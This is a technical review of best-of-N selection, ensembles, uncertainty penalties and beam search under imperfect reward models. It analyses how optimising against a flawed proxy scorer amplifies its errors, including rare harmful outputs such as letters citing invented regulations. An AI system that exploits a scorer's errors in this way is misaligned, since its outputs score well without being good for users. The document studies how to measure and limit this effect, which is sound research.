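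Mean reward and win rate can rank two rules in opposite orders. Suppose the base model writes letters to a landlord, half worth 80 points and half worth 90. It also writes harmful letters worth 0, but too rarely to affect its averages. A rule that picks a letter at random averages 85 points and has a win rate of 50%. A second rule returns a 90-point letter 90% of the time and a harmful letter 10% of the time. It averages only 81 points, but its win rate is 67.5%.

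The random choice has the higher mean reward, but the second rule has the higher win rate. So one theorem can show that best-of-N is nearly optimal for win rate while another shows that it is suboptimal for mean reward. The two theorems also use different measures of the scorer's error.

When every answer is either right or wrong, the win rate is 50% plus half the difference in accuracy between the rule and the base model, so win rate and accuracy rank rules in the same order. Huang and colleagues found best-of-N hard to improve on in this setting.

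For open-ended answers, the choice of measure should depend on how much harm a bad answer can do. Win rate seems reasonable if the worst outcome is a dull reply, but it is a poor guide when a rare answer does serious harm, because it counts that answer as one ordinary loss.

### Best-of-Tails: choosing the caution for each prompt

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) proposes adjusting the selection rule to each prompt, on the premise that the distribution of the highest scores shows whether selection should be bold or cautious.

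They rescale the scores to lie between 0 and 1, and assume that the chance of a score within u of the maximum is about u^(1/κ). The number κ describes the upper tail, and equals 1 when scores are uniformly distributed. A large κ means that many outputs score close to the maximum, which Hsu and colleagues call a heavy tail. This kind of heavy tail is unrelated to the heavy-tailed scoring errors that can make a KL limit ineffective.

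To estimate κ they use the Hill estimator, a standard statistical tool for tails. It takes the K highest scores and compares their distance from the maximum with that of the next score down:

κ = average over the top K of log((1 − next score)/(1 − score))

If the three highest scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, their distances from 1 are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. With K = 2, κ is the average of log(0.4/0.1) and log(0.4/0.2), or 1.04. Hsu and colleagues set K to about √N. The standard error of the estimate is then roughly 18% of κ with 1,024 candidates and 38% with 50, and they warn that the estimate can be unreliable with fewer than 50 candidates.

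The estimate sets a number α between 1 and 2:

α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀)

where κ₀ is the median κ across prompts, so a typical prompt gets α = 1.5. The number selects a member of the Tsallis family of divergences. With w as the density ratio, the Tsallis divergence is the base model's average of w^α, minus 1, all divided by α − 1. It approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1, and equals the chi-squared divergence at α = 2.

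Finally, the rule draws one of the N candidates at random, giving a candidate with score s the weight

(1 + (α − 1)s/λ)^(1/(α−1))

With α near 1, this is soft best-of-N with β = 1/λ. With α = 2, the weight is 1 + s/λ. If λ = 0.1, a candidate scoring 1 is about 22,000 times as likely to be selected as one scoring 0 when α is near 1. The factor is 36 at α = 1.5 and 11 at α = 2.

Hsu and colleagues tested this on the same kinds of mathematics and multiple-choice questions as Huang and colleagues, with three language models, four reward models and up to 1,024 candidates. They also used AlpacaFarm, a set of open-ended instructions, with a separate reward model's scores as the measure of true quality. In their results, reported mainly as curves, the performance of plain and soft best-of-N often declined at large N, while that of the cautious rule with α = 2 stopped improving early.

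Best-of-Tails avoided both problems in many settings, though it didn't always outperform the other rules. On competition mathematics with answers by Mistral-7B and scores from Gemma-RM, it beat all of them. On the multiple-choice questions with a Llama model and Llama-RM, it only matched best-of-N. On school mathematics with Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-RM, it performed similarly to the cautious rule.

The cautious rule in these tests is labelled inference-time pessimism, but it lacks the threshold Huang and colleagues use. Suppose three candidates score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. With weights of 1 + s/λ, where s is the score, the best candidate is chosen at most 45% of the time, however small λ is. With the threshold, it is always chosen once λ is 0.1 or less. The early plateau may therefore be a weakness of the simplified version rather than of pessimism itself.

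### Does the shape of the scores reveal the danger?

Scores alone can't show whether the highest ones are wrong. Two reward models could give the same scores to the same candidates, with one model's scores equal to true reward and the other's highest-scoring 1% of outputs worthless. Best-of-Tails would calculate the same κ and α for both and select in the same way, although the bold selection that suits the first model would be disastrous with the second. In the audit by Gui and colleagues, the spread of the highest scores was worse than guessing at predicting which reward models needed a cap.

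The theory behind Best-of-Tails doesn't link κ to errors either. It takes ε as given and shows that each rule could amplify it by a factor of up to √(1 + χ²), where χ² is the rule's chi-squared divergence from the base model. The table gives this factor for λ = 0.1, with Hsu and colleagues' tail formula applied to the whole range of scores.

| κ | Outputs scoring above 0.9 | Amplification, soft best-of-N | Amplification, weights 1 + s/λ |
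|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost none | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| 1 | 10% | 2.2 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 79% | 1.11 | 1.02 |

Hsu and colleagues recommend caution when κ is large, but here soft best-of-N amplifies errors least in that case. When most outputs score close to the maximum, their weights are similar and selection hardly changes the base model's behaviour. Amplification is greatest at κ = 0.1, the value of κ₀ in the AlpacaFarm test and so typical of its prompts. Hsu and colleagues argue that shifts are naturally mild when κ is small, but their formula for this is accurate only if κ is also much smaller than λ. Selecting boldly may still make sense when high scores are rare, because there is then more to gain, provided those scores are right.

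The estimate also depends on the maximum score the developer assumes, because many reward models have no natural maximum. In the example with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, doubling the assumed maximum changes the scores to 0.45, 0.4 and 0.3 and lowers κ from 1.04 to 0.20. Using the median κ as κ₀ partly corrects for this, but only if the change affects all prompts similarly.

The reported improvements may still be real, but they may come from the intermediate weighting itself, since the fixed rules in the comparison use only the two extremes, α near 1 and α = 2. Giving every prompt the same intermediate α, or shuffling the estimates of κ among prompts, would test this. If accuracy stayed the same, the tail estimate would be unnecessary.

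## Reward-model ensembles and penalties for unfamiliar outputs

Chi-squared pessimism treats candidates with equal scores alike, although a reward model's scores deserve less trust on candidates unlike the answers in its training comparisons. A developer who could identify these unfamiliar candidates could lower only their scores. A candidate may be unfamiliar if several reward models' scores for it disagree, or if a small network trained on typical outputs to predict the reward model's internal representations fails to predict them for that candidate.

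### Several reward models instead of one

An ensemble is a group of k reward models, R_1 to R_k, usually trained on the same comparisons from different random starting points. The developer combines each candidate's k scores into one and then runs best-of-N as usual. The simplest combination is the mean, m. Two more cautious ones are

- the lowest score: min(R_1, …, R_k)
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance: m − λ × (1/k) × Σ (R_i − m)²

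Taking the minimum gives a candidate a high score only if every model gives it a high score. The variance penalty lowers a candidate's score when the models' scores for it differ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Both rules need the models' scores to share a zero point, which training on comparisons does not set. If one model scored every answer to a prompt ten points lower than the other models did, the minimum would always come from that model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevent this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

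In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) tested the three rules against a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Their standard ensemble had five proxies of 44 million parameters each, which differed only in the random starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the training data. They selected from up to 12,500 candidates. In one version, they reversed 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

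At the largest N, ensembles achieved gold scores up to about 30% higher than the average single model with exact labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy labels (the abstract says 70%). Using the members' minimum score or penalising variance between their scores showed no over-optimisation with either kind of label. Using the mean score did lead to over-optimisation with noisy labels, because one model's large overestimate can still raise the mean. Ensembles of four models did noticeably better than ensembles of three, and adding a fifth helped little.

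These percentages compare results at N = 12,500, where a single model may be well past its peak. A developer who had already capped N would probably gain less from an ensemble. Random label errors also favour ensembles, since models with different starting points can fit them differently.

### Errors that every model shares

Suppose model i's score is the true reward plus s + e_i, where s is an error common to all the models and e_i is that model's own error. The lowest score is then the true reward plus s plus the smallest e_i, and the variance across models depends only on the e_i. Using the lowest score or penalising variance therefore removes none of s, however many models the developer adds.

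For example, three reward models score three drafts of the letter about the boiler. Draft A is sound, draft B rambles, and draft C cites an invented regulation, which leads all three models to give it a high score.

| Draft | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5.67 | 6 |
| B | 12 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 0.67 | 3 |
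| C | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 7.67 | 1 |

With only A and B as candidates, the mean picks B, while both cautious rules correctly pick A. When C is added, all three rules pick C, the worst draft. Raising λ doesn't help, because the models' scores for A are spread exactly as widely as their scores for C.

Shared error also limits the benefit of averaging. In the earlier normal example, where error and true reward have equal variance, best-of-1,000 gives a mean true reward of 2.29. Averaging five models with independent errors would raise this to 2.96. If the models share half of their error variance, averaging five gives 2.56, and adding more models cannot raise it above 2.65.

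Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much error real reward models share. They trained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and turned each copy into a reward model five times for each task. The 25 reward models for a task at each size were about equally accurate on comparisons like those in the training data, but their scores differed much more on outputs chosen by best-of-N selection. When a 3-billion-parameter model chose the best of 64 Reddit summaries, the gain over an unselected summary was 2.21 points by its own scores, 1.96 by the scores of models that shared its pretraining, and 1.68 by the scores of models with different pretraining. Rescoring with models that shared its pretraining therefore exposed less than half as much overestimation as rescoring with the others.

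Ensembles with different pretraining also chose better outputs:

| Task | Single model | Same pretraining, mean | Same pretraining, minimum | Different pretraining, mean | Different pretraining, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, N = 64 | 85.3 | 87.3 | 86.8 | 90.0 | 88.3 |
| Assistant answers, N = 32 | 77.9 | 80.5 | 78.8 | 81.6 | 79.2 |

*Percentage of prompts on which the selected output beat an unselected one, as judged by a larger reward model. All selecting models have 3 billion parameters.*

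The judge here was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles, so it may share some of their errors. But PaLM 2, a separate language model, also preferred the ensembles' choices to the single models' on both tasks. The mean did better than the minimum, unlike in the noisy-label experiment. With 64 candidates or fewer, there was probably little over-optimisation for the minimum to prevent.

The clearest shared errors appeared when Eisenstein and colleagues used the ensembles for reinforcement learning, which changed the language models' outputs much more than best-of-64 did. About half of the assistant's answers became lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training comparisons. Reddit summaries doubled in length, while summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. Training against individual members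 produced the same habits, so disagreement among the members did not reveal them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for close decisions but underestimate it for outputs far from the training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

### Newer estimates of uncertainty

Pretraining every ensemble member separately takes a lot of compute, and some later work avoids it. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) puts ten scoring layers on one shared Gemma network, which takes about 9 gigabytes of storage instead of about 90 for ten full models. The ten layers disagree about some benchmark answers, but they all use the same internal features, so they are likely to share more errors than separately pretrained models would.

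*RewardUQ* (2026) compares two kinds of ensemble with two other ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty. Each method gives every answer a range of plausible scores, and counts as confident about a comparison if the two answers' ranges don't overlap. A good method is often confident when it is right and rarely confident when it is wrong. No method was consistently best, and the size and prior training of the underlying network mattered more than the choice of method. The tests used ordinary benchmark comparisons, so they don't show which method would best resist over-optimisation when selecting from many answers.

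One of the methods, a Bayesian linear model, needs no disagreement among models. If z is the list of an output's internal features, its uncertainty is

√(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

where H is a matrix built from the feature differences between the answers in each training comparison. The uncertainty is large when z points in a direction in which the compared answers hardly differed. This method scored best in most settings, though an ensemble beat it on one of the three training datasets.

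### Caution: penalising prediction error

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, detect unfamiliar outputs with a single reward model. They adapt a technique from reinforcement learning that makes agents curious. A small network learns to predict some feature of the situations an agent has met, and the agent earns a bonus wherever the prediction is poor, which encourages it to explore. Caution turns the bonus into a penalty:

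1. Run typical answers through the first ten layers of the reward model and record the resulting internal features, T.
2. Train a smaller network, the predictor, to produce features P that match T on those answers.
3. For each new candidate, calculate the squared distance between P and T.
4. Subtract λ times this distance from the proxy score, and return the candidate with the highest result.

The training answers need no human labels. For training, Yu and colleagues used up to 5,000 answers that the base model, Llama-3.2-3B, gave to school mathematics questions. They put scores and prediction errors on a common scale before combining them.

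The main test used a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project to select among 1 to 512 answers. On school mathematics, accuracy under plain best-of-N rose to 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at N = 512. With caution, it peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at N = 512. Yu and colleagues describe this as a steady improvement with N, but by their own figures accuracy fell 1.5 points from its peak.

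They then applied the same predictor, without retraining, to competition mathematics and to BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks.

| Task | Plain best-of-N | Score with caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 79.3 / 71.5 | 82.6 / 81.1 | 81.3 / 80.3 |
| Competition mathematics | 11.5 / 8.5 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 13.6 / 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 / 1.7 | 18.5 / 11.0 | 22.9 / 22.1 |

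*Percentage of correct answers at the best N, then at N = 512. "Caution alone" ignores the proxy score and picks the most familiar answer.*

On the two harder tasks, the best results came from ignoring the reward model. Even on school mathematics, the best setting gave the penalty 80% of the weight and the score only 20%. (The appendix gives λ as both 0.2 and 0.8, but only 0.8 fits the main results.) These experiments therefore show that familiarity can replace a bad score, but they give less evidence about whether it improves a good one. The penalty would probably have had much less to correct in the four reward models that Gui and colleagues tested on mathematics.

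The choice of features mattered a lot. When the predictor learned to match a random network's features instead of the reward model's, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 75%. Predictors that copied the reward model's architecture had about half the prediction error of simpler ones but gave slightly lower accuracy. Yu and colleagues think a very good predictor also predicts the features of unfamiliar answers, so it no longer detects them.

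Caution takes less computation than an ensemble of separate networks. The reward model already calculates T when it scores a candidate, so Caution mainly adds one pass through the predictor. Yu and colleagues estimate that calculating the penalty takes about as much computation as scoring, whereas using five separate reward models multiplies the scoring computation by five. Training the predictor requires a graphics processor with at least 24 gigabytes of memory.

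### Why the penalty helps in theory

The paper's theorem describes each output by a list of normally distributed features. True reward is a weighted sum of the familiar features only. The proxy score equals true reward plus b·u, where u lists the unfamiliar features and b contains the mistaken weights that the reward model gives them. The predictor matches the reward model on familiar features and errs in proportion to the length of u, written ‖u‖. The penalised score is then

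true reward + b·u − λ‖u‖

1. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, b·u is at most ‖b‖ × ‖u‖. If λ is at least ‖b‖, the penalised score never exceeds true reward.
2. The selected candidate's true reward is therefore at least its penalised score, which in turn is at least the penalised score of the truly best candidate.
3. If the unfamiliar features are independent of true reward, b·u averages zero for that best candidate. Its penalised score is then on average only λ times the mean of ‖u‖ below its true reward. (The proof uses this independence, although the theorem doesn't state it.)

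The loss compared with always choosing the truly best candidate is thus at most λ times the mean of ‖u‖ for any N. Under plain best-of-N, the loss is a fixed fraction of the best candidate's true reward, so it keeps growing with N.

In the earlier normal example, suppose the scoring error is a single unfamiliar feature u and the penalty is exactly |u|. The penalty then cancels the error for the half of candidates with positive u and lowers the scores of the rest below their true reward. With 1,000 candidates, about 500 are therefore scored correctly, and the winner's true reward is on average at least that of the best of them, about 3.0. Plain best-of-1,000 averages 2.29.

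The theorem assumes that unfamiliar features never improve an output, so the penalty does not favour worse answers on average. It also assumes that the proxy score is exactly accurate for familiar outputs. Both assumptions can fail in practice.

### When the familiar answer is wrong

Suppose a candidate solves a problem correctly by an unusual method, with a proxy score two standard deviations above average and a prediction error 1.5 standard deviations above. With the weights from the main experiment, its total is 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1.5 = −0.8. A wrong answer in the usual style might have an average proxy score and a prediction error half a standard deviation below average, for a total of +0.4. Caution would then select the wrong answer, even though the reward model scored the correct one higher.

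This problem seldom appears in school mathematics, because the usual style and the right answer often occur together. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model gave its highest score among 1,000 answers to a long solution that miscalculated how much laundry someone had done and left out the required marker before the final number. Caution lowered it to 996th place. For another question, caution raised a short, correct answer in the required format from 976th place to first.

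Much of the improvement may come from formatting. Yu and colleagues note that most answers to easier problems contain the right number, but some break the format rule, and the penalty filters these out. A simple program could check the format without a predictor. Comparing the penalty with best-of-N run only on answers that pass such a check would show how much the penalty adds beyond enforcing the format.

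A further difficulty is that the predictor is trained on the base model's answers, so it learns what is typical of that model, including its typical mistakes. A developer wants to know which outputs differ from those used to train the reward model. If one draft letter in ten cites an invented regulation, the predictor's training data includes hundreds of examples, and it probably learns to predict their features well. The penalty for such a letter would then be small, even if no annotator had compared letters of that kind. If the developer has access to the answers from the original comparisons, training the predictor on those would better serve the aim.

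The penalty can also miss a rare fault that changes only a few words of an otherwise ordinary letter. An ensemble could miss the same fault if every member gives high scores to confident legal citations. The factor-N limit on rare harm still holds under both methods, but neither guarantees a lower limit.

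## Beam search guided by scores for partial answers

The factor-N limit on rare harm applies to a system that selects once, among finished answers, but beam search selects after every step. The system draws several possible first steps and keeps the few with the highest scores (the beam). It then draws several continuations of each and again keeps the few that score highest, repeating this until the answers are complete. The number of partial answers kept is the beam width. The scores often come from a process reward model.

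Suppose a system with a beam width of 2 works on a three-step mathematics problem. It draws three first steps, A, B and C, which score 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, and drops C. It then draws two continuations each for A and B. A's score 0.4 and 0.6, and B's score 0.9 and 0.3, so the beam keeps A's 0.6 and B's 0.9. A third round completes the answers, and the user receives the one with the highest score. The system can't return to C, even if C was the right approach and only looked clumsy at first. Best-of-3 would have completed all three answers before scoring any of them.

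Selecting among partial answers can save a lot of computation. Suppose an answer has ten steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, so one answer in 1,024 is correct. Sampling four complete answers produces at least one correct answer about 0.4% of the time. Choosing the best of four continuations at every step also generates 40 steps, but it succeeds 52% of the time if the scorer never errs.

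### Why a cap per step does not cap the search

Repeated selection amplifies a scorer's mistaken preferences as much as its correct ones. Choosing the best of N continuations at each step makes any continuation at most N times as likely as it would be without selection. These factors multiply over L steps, so a complete answer can become up to N^L times as likely. With four candidates per step and ten steps, the limit is about a million.

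Beam search also compares continuations of different partial answers, but a similar limit holds. The full tree, in which every partial answer has m continuations whether or not the search keeps it, contains m^L complete answers. Each of them, taken alone, is an ordinary output of the base model. Beam search returns one of these answers, so its expected hidden cost is at most m^L times the base model's, whatever the beam width.

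Some faults stay far below the limit. If an invented regulation can enter a letter at only one step, with the same small probability whatever came before, selection multiplies its frequency by at most the number of candidates compared at that step. The factors from separate steps multiply together when a fault needs several unlikely steps, as in the earlier example of a disaster that needed ten.

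To keep the overall factor at or below 100 across ten steps, a developer could use only about 1.6 candidates per step, or ten candidates at two of the steps and no selection at the others. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *When LLM Meets Tree Search* that finer steps allow more flexible guidance but increase branching and computation. Finer steps also give selection more opportunities to compound.

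### Wide beams in machine translation

Translation systems used beam search long before language models wrote step-by-step solutions. They built a sentence word by word and scored each partial translation by the system's own log-probability. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, found that translations almost always got worse beyond some beam size, which ranged from 4 to about 30 depending on the languages. The main cause was that wider beams found shorter translations. Every extra word multiplies a sentence's probability by a number below 1, so the score favours shorter translations. Adjusting the scores for length helped, but large beams still reduced quality.

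In one Russian-English system, described in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), widening the beam from 10 to 1,000 lowered BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, by over 20 points and left 37.3% of the outputs empty. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built an exact search that always finds the highest-scoring translation. The highest-scoring translation was often the empty sentence, and ordinary beam search missed it for more than half of the sentences.

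A narrow beam thus worked well partly because it failed to find the highest-scoring outputs. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, likens relying on a narrow beam to fighting fire with fire, since the beam size becomes another setting to tune for each new training method. Correcting the score worked better. In the Russian-English system, adding a tuned bonus for each word recovered 22 points at a beam size of 1,000, making the result 0.8 points better than that of the uncorrected system with a beam size of 10.

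### A predicted largest useful width

The translation error was systematic. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) argue in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* that purely random errors also limit useful beam width. They consider one selection among n candidates, where one candidate is right and its true quality is Δ higher than the others'. Each score includes an independent normal error with standard deviation σ.

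1. The right candidate's score equals its true quality on average, because it is a single draw.
2. The highest score among the n−1 wrong candidates exceeds their true quality by about σ√(2 log(n−1)) on average. This is the optimizer's curse.
3. The best wrong candidate catches up when this excess equals Δ, which happens at n = 1 + e^(Δ²/(2σ²)).

In this version of beam search, a beam of width k draws k continuations of each of its k partial answers, so n is k². The largest useful width is the square root of the n in step 3, rounded down. This width depends heavily on the scorer. If Δ is one standard deviation of the error, the predicted width is 1, which means no selection. If Δ is two, three or four standard deviations, the predicted width is 2, 9 or 54, respectively.

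Dalal and colleagues' derivation doesn't establish their conclusion that search beyond this width degrades performance. It compares the right candidate with the best wrong one, but it would need to compare selecting by score with drawing at random. With Δ = σ and 16 candidates, far beyond the predicted limit, the right candidate has the highest score about 26% of the time, whereas a random draw would find it 6% of the time.

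The model also assumes exactly one right candidate however many the system draws, so a wider search lowers the share of right candidates. A base model that gets a step right half the time would produce about eight right candidates out of 16. If that share stays fixed, drawing more candidates never lowers the expected quality of the one selected, by a result that Gui and colleagues proved for independent normal errors. Dalal and colleagues describe their width as a lower bound on the safe width, which leaves open whether a wider beam does harm.

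### Results with two scorers

The experiments tested beam widths from 1 to 4 on MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. Three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters wrote the answers in up to 24 steps. One scorer was perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model. Each model scored its own reasoning, and more predictable text scored higher. The other scorer was Math-Shepherd, a process reward model that estimates the probability that the latest step is correct.

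| Model | Scorer | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Perplexity | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Perplexity | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Process reward model | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Process reward model | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Process reward model | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |

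*Percentage of correct answers. Width 1 involves no selection.*

The process reward model clearly guided the search better than perplexity did. The evidence that perplexity lowered accuracy is weaker. Llama's accuracy fell by 5.4 points, with standard errors of 1.3 at width 1 and 3.4 at width 4, and Mistral's fell by 3.9 points, with standard errors of 1.6 and 2.7. With the process reward model, accuracy was highest at the widest beam tested, so its peak is unknown. Width 4 already took about a week on one graphics processor for each subject and repeat.

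These results don't confirm the formula, because the researchers never measured Δ/σ independently. They inferred a limit of 1 for perplexity and at least 4 for the process reward model from the same accuracies that the formula was meant to predict. If the declines with perplexity are real, independent noise of equal size is an unlikely cause. A model may assign lower perplexity to some fluent but mistaken reasoning than to correct reasoning, which would be a systematic error like the one in translation.

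In one high-school biology case with 12 candidates, Mistral gave a path to the wrong answer a score of −3.0405 and a path to the right answer −3.0496. In that subject, the top two scores differed by less than 0.1 in 44% of 2,770 selections. Dalal and colleagues treat such small margins as a sign of a poor scorer, although two equally good candidates would also get similar scores.

More usefully, they suggest comparing width 2 with width 1 on a small validation set. In their data, this would have led to the right choice for all three models with both scorers. They also propose subtracting the expected overestimate from the highest score, but have not tested this. Like Smith and Winkler's adjustment, it would not change which candidate wins when all the scores are equally noisy.

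### When exact scores mislead beam search

Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, show that beam search can fail even when the scores are exact. They score a partial answer by its value, which is the average final reward if the base model completes the answer unaided. Developers often train process reward models to predict this value, because they can estimate it by completing a partial answer many times and averaging the final rewards.

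Suppose an answer consists of 20 yes-or-no choices, which the base model makes at random. If the first choice is "yes", the reward is always 1/512. If it is "no", the reward is 1 when the last ten choices are also "no", and 0 otherwise. The base model chooses "no" ten times in a row with probability 1/1,024, so the value (the expected reward) is twice as high after "yes". This remains true through the tenth choice, so a beam of up to 512 partial answers drops every one that began with "no". The search ends with a reward of about 0.002. If the search had kept even one partial answer that began with "no", the exact values would have guided it through the last ten choices to a reward of 1.

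Rohatgi and colleagues therefore aim to sample answers instead of maximising the score. Their target gives each complete answer a probability proportional to its base-model probability times a weight. The weight can be the exponential of a scaled reward, as in exponential tilting, or simply 1 for answers that pass a check and 0 for the rest. In the example, sampling in proportion to reward earns at least 1/3 on average. (They acknowledge that beam search does better in some other cases.)

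With exact values, a system can sample from this target one step at a time by choosing each continuation with probability proportional to its base probability times its value. But small errors in the values can build up. Suppose a text consists of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, all equally likely under the base model, and passes if it contains no *c*. Then *a* and *b* are equally likely under the target. If the estimated value is 10% too high whenever the latest letter is *a*, the system chooses *a* 52.4% of the time. That adds about 24 extra *a*s to a text of 1,000 letters, or 1.5 standard deviations, and the excess reaches nearly five standard deviations in a text of 10,000 letters. Every text still passes, but longer texts are less typical of the target.

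### Sampling with backtracking

The remedy, an algorithm called VGB, can undo steps. It treats the partial answers as a tree and takes a random walk on it:

1. Start from the empty answer.
2. Give each possible continuation a weight equal to its base probability times its estimated value. Give the option of removing the latest step a weight equal to the current partial answer's estimated value.
3. With probability one half, stay put. Otherwise, move to one of these options with probability proportional to its weight.
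4. After a fixed number of moves, return the current answer if it is complete, and start again if it isn't.

Suppose the current partial answer has an estimated value of 0.2, and its two equally likely continuations have values of 0.3 and 0.1. The weights are 0.2 for going back, and 0.15 and 0.05 for the two continuations, so the search goes back half the time. If both continuations instead have a value of 0.05, their weights shrink to 0.025 each and the search goes back 80% of the time. The search is therefore likely to undo a step that looked good but leads to low-value continuations.

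Errors in the intermediate values affect how long the walk takes, but not the target it reaches. Multiplying the weights at each partial answer by the base model's probability of reaching it makes the weight for adding a step equal the weight for removing it, on every link in the tree. Both equal the base probability of the longer answer times its estimated value. When the weights match in this way, the walk visits each point, in the long run, in proportion to the total weight of its links. A complete answer has only one link, whose weight is the answer's base probability times its final weight, so the walk visits complete answers in the proportions the target requires.

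This argument requires the exact weight for every complete answer. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if every intermediate estimate is also within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value, about H²(1+ε)⁴ moves are enough for an answer of H steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. The walk ends on a complete answer with probability at least 1/(8(1+ε)H), so it may need around H restarts. The total number of moves therefore grows roughly as H³, though a modification reduces this to H². Sampling complete answers until one passes can take exponentially many attempts in H.

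For a pass-or-fail check, the target's density ratio is 1 divided by the share of the base model's answers that pass. In the earlier case of ten steps with even odds, this ratio is 1,024, whereas four candidates per step could allow a ratio of about a million. As with unit tests, wrong answers can still pass the check.

### Which errors backtracking tolerates

It is hard to guarantee that estimates are never wrong by more than a fixed factor. A second theorem requires only that the ratio between estimated and true value, and its inverse, average at most 1 + ε under the target distribution. It doesn't require the exact final weight either, but its guarantee is much weaker. Except for answers that make up a share δ of the target's probability, the walk's probability of producing an answer is lower than the target's by at most a factor of 48H(1+ε)²/δ. For ten steps (H = 10) with ε and δ both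 at 0.1, that factor is about 5,800. A developer would then have to run the walk thousands of times and apply best-of-N to the results.

For a single selection, the pessimistic rule of Huang and colleagues needed only a small mean squared error on the base model's outputs. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this is not enough when there are many steps and no access to the true final reward. No algorithm can then get an equivalent of the second theorem, even if the mean squared errors are small under both the base model and the target. An unlikely early step can lead to partial answers that the base model rarely produces. These add little to its average error, so the estimates for them can be useless even when that average is small. A small absolute error can also be large relative to a tiny true value.

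The experiments mostly measured how closely the outputs matched the target distribution. When a small Qwen model wrote test cases for a Python function, the error in the distribution of their lengths was 92 with step-by-step sampling and 70 with backtracking, which made little difference to their variety. When the model had to write English without the letter "e", GPT-4o-mini judged the backtracking version more coherent. Backtracking usually needed more computation to achieve these benefits. The implementation stopped at the first complete answer instead of after a fixed number of moves, so the theorems don't strictly cover it. No experiment tested whether backtracking prevents over-optimisation of a faulty final score.

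### Discarding unlikely continuations

He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, use beam search without a process reward model. As in machine translation, the search ranks partial answers by their probability under the base model. A reward model then picks among the complete answers left in the beam. They assume that the developer can only sample from the base model, so the search estimates each token's probability from its frequency among N draws.

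Rare tokens can distort this estimate. Suppose each correct token has a probability of 1/50 and the system draws 1,000 tokens at every point. Two correct tokens in a row have a probability of 1/2,500. A wrong token with a true probability of 1/100,000 gets an estimate of 1/1,000 if it is drawn once. If the base model then gives the next token a probability close to 1, this path ranks above the correct one. A large vocabulary can produce hundreds of such paths, enough to fill the beam.

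Confidence-filtered beam search, or CF-Beam, discards any token whose frequency falls below a threshold before it ranks the rest. In the example, a threshold of 1% removes the tokens that appeared once and almost always keeps the correct one. Let C be 1 divided by the lowest probability of any correct token. He et al. construct cases in which unfiltered beam search loses the correct answer at least half the time if N is at most C²/16. With the filter, N only has to grow roughly in proportion to C.

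Their bound on regret for an answer of L tokens has two parts. The first is the chance that the search loses the correct answer, at most

L e^(−N/(2CL²)) + (2C/b) e^(−κ²N/(48C))

where b is the beam width and κ measures how clearly the base model favours the correct answer. With C = 50, L = 10 and κ = 1, bringing this below 1% takes about 69,000 draws for every partial answer in the beam. That is still far fewer than the roughly 10^17 complete answers it would take to see the correct one once by plain sampling, if every correct token has a probability of 1/50.

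The second part comes from the reward model. It includes the term 2√(ε²/P), where ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the base model's outputs and P is the base model's probability of writing the whole correct answer. Widening the beam or drawing more samples does not reduce this term. If ε² is 0.01 and the base model gets each token right 80% of the time, the term is about 0.6 for a ten-token answer and 17 for a forty-token answer, while the maximum reward is 1. A matching lower bound shows that this dependence on ε² and P is unavoidable in the worst case. Filtering reduces the computation needed to find the correct answer, but it does not stop the reward model's errors from compounding with length.

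The theorem also assumes that at every length t, the correct beginning's average log-probability per token exceeds that of any other beginning by at least κ. This is very demanding, because if another answer differs from the correct one only at token t, the correct token must be at least e^(κt) times as likely as the alternative, or about 150 times for κ = 0.1 and t = 50. Anyone who could read the model's probabilities would then find the correct answer without a beam, by always taking the most likely token. He and colleagues show that without the assumption, the search can lose the correct answer however many tokens it draws.

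### Tests of the filter

In simulations that satisfied this assumption, the filter helped most when the correct answer was rare. He and colleagues also tested Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 500 matrix multiplications, with 12 draws per partial answer. The correct token's probability is unknown in practice, so they set the threshold at a fraction γ of the most common token's frequency. With γ = 0.3, if the most common token appeared eight times, the filter kept only tokens that appeared at least three times.

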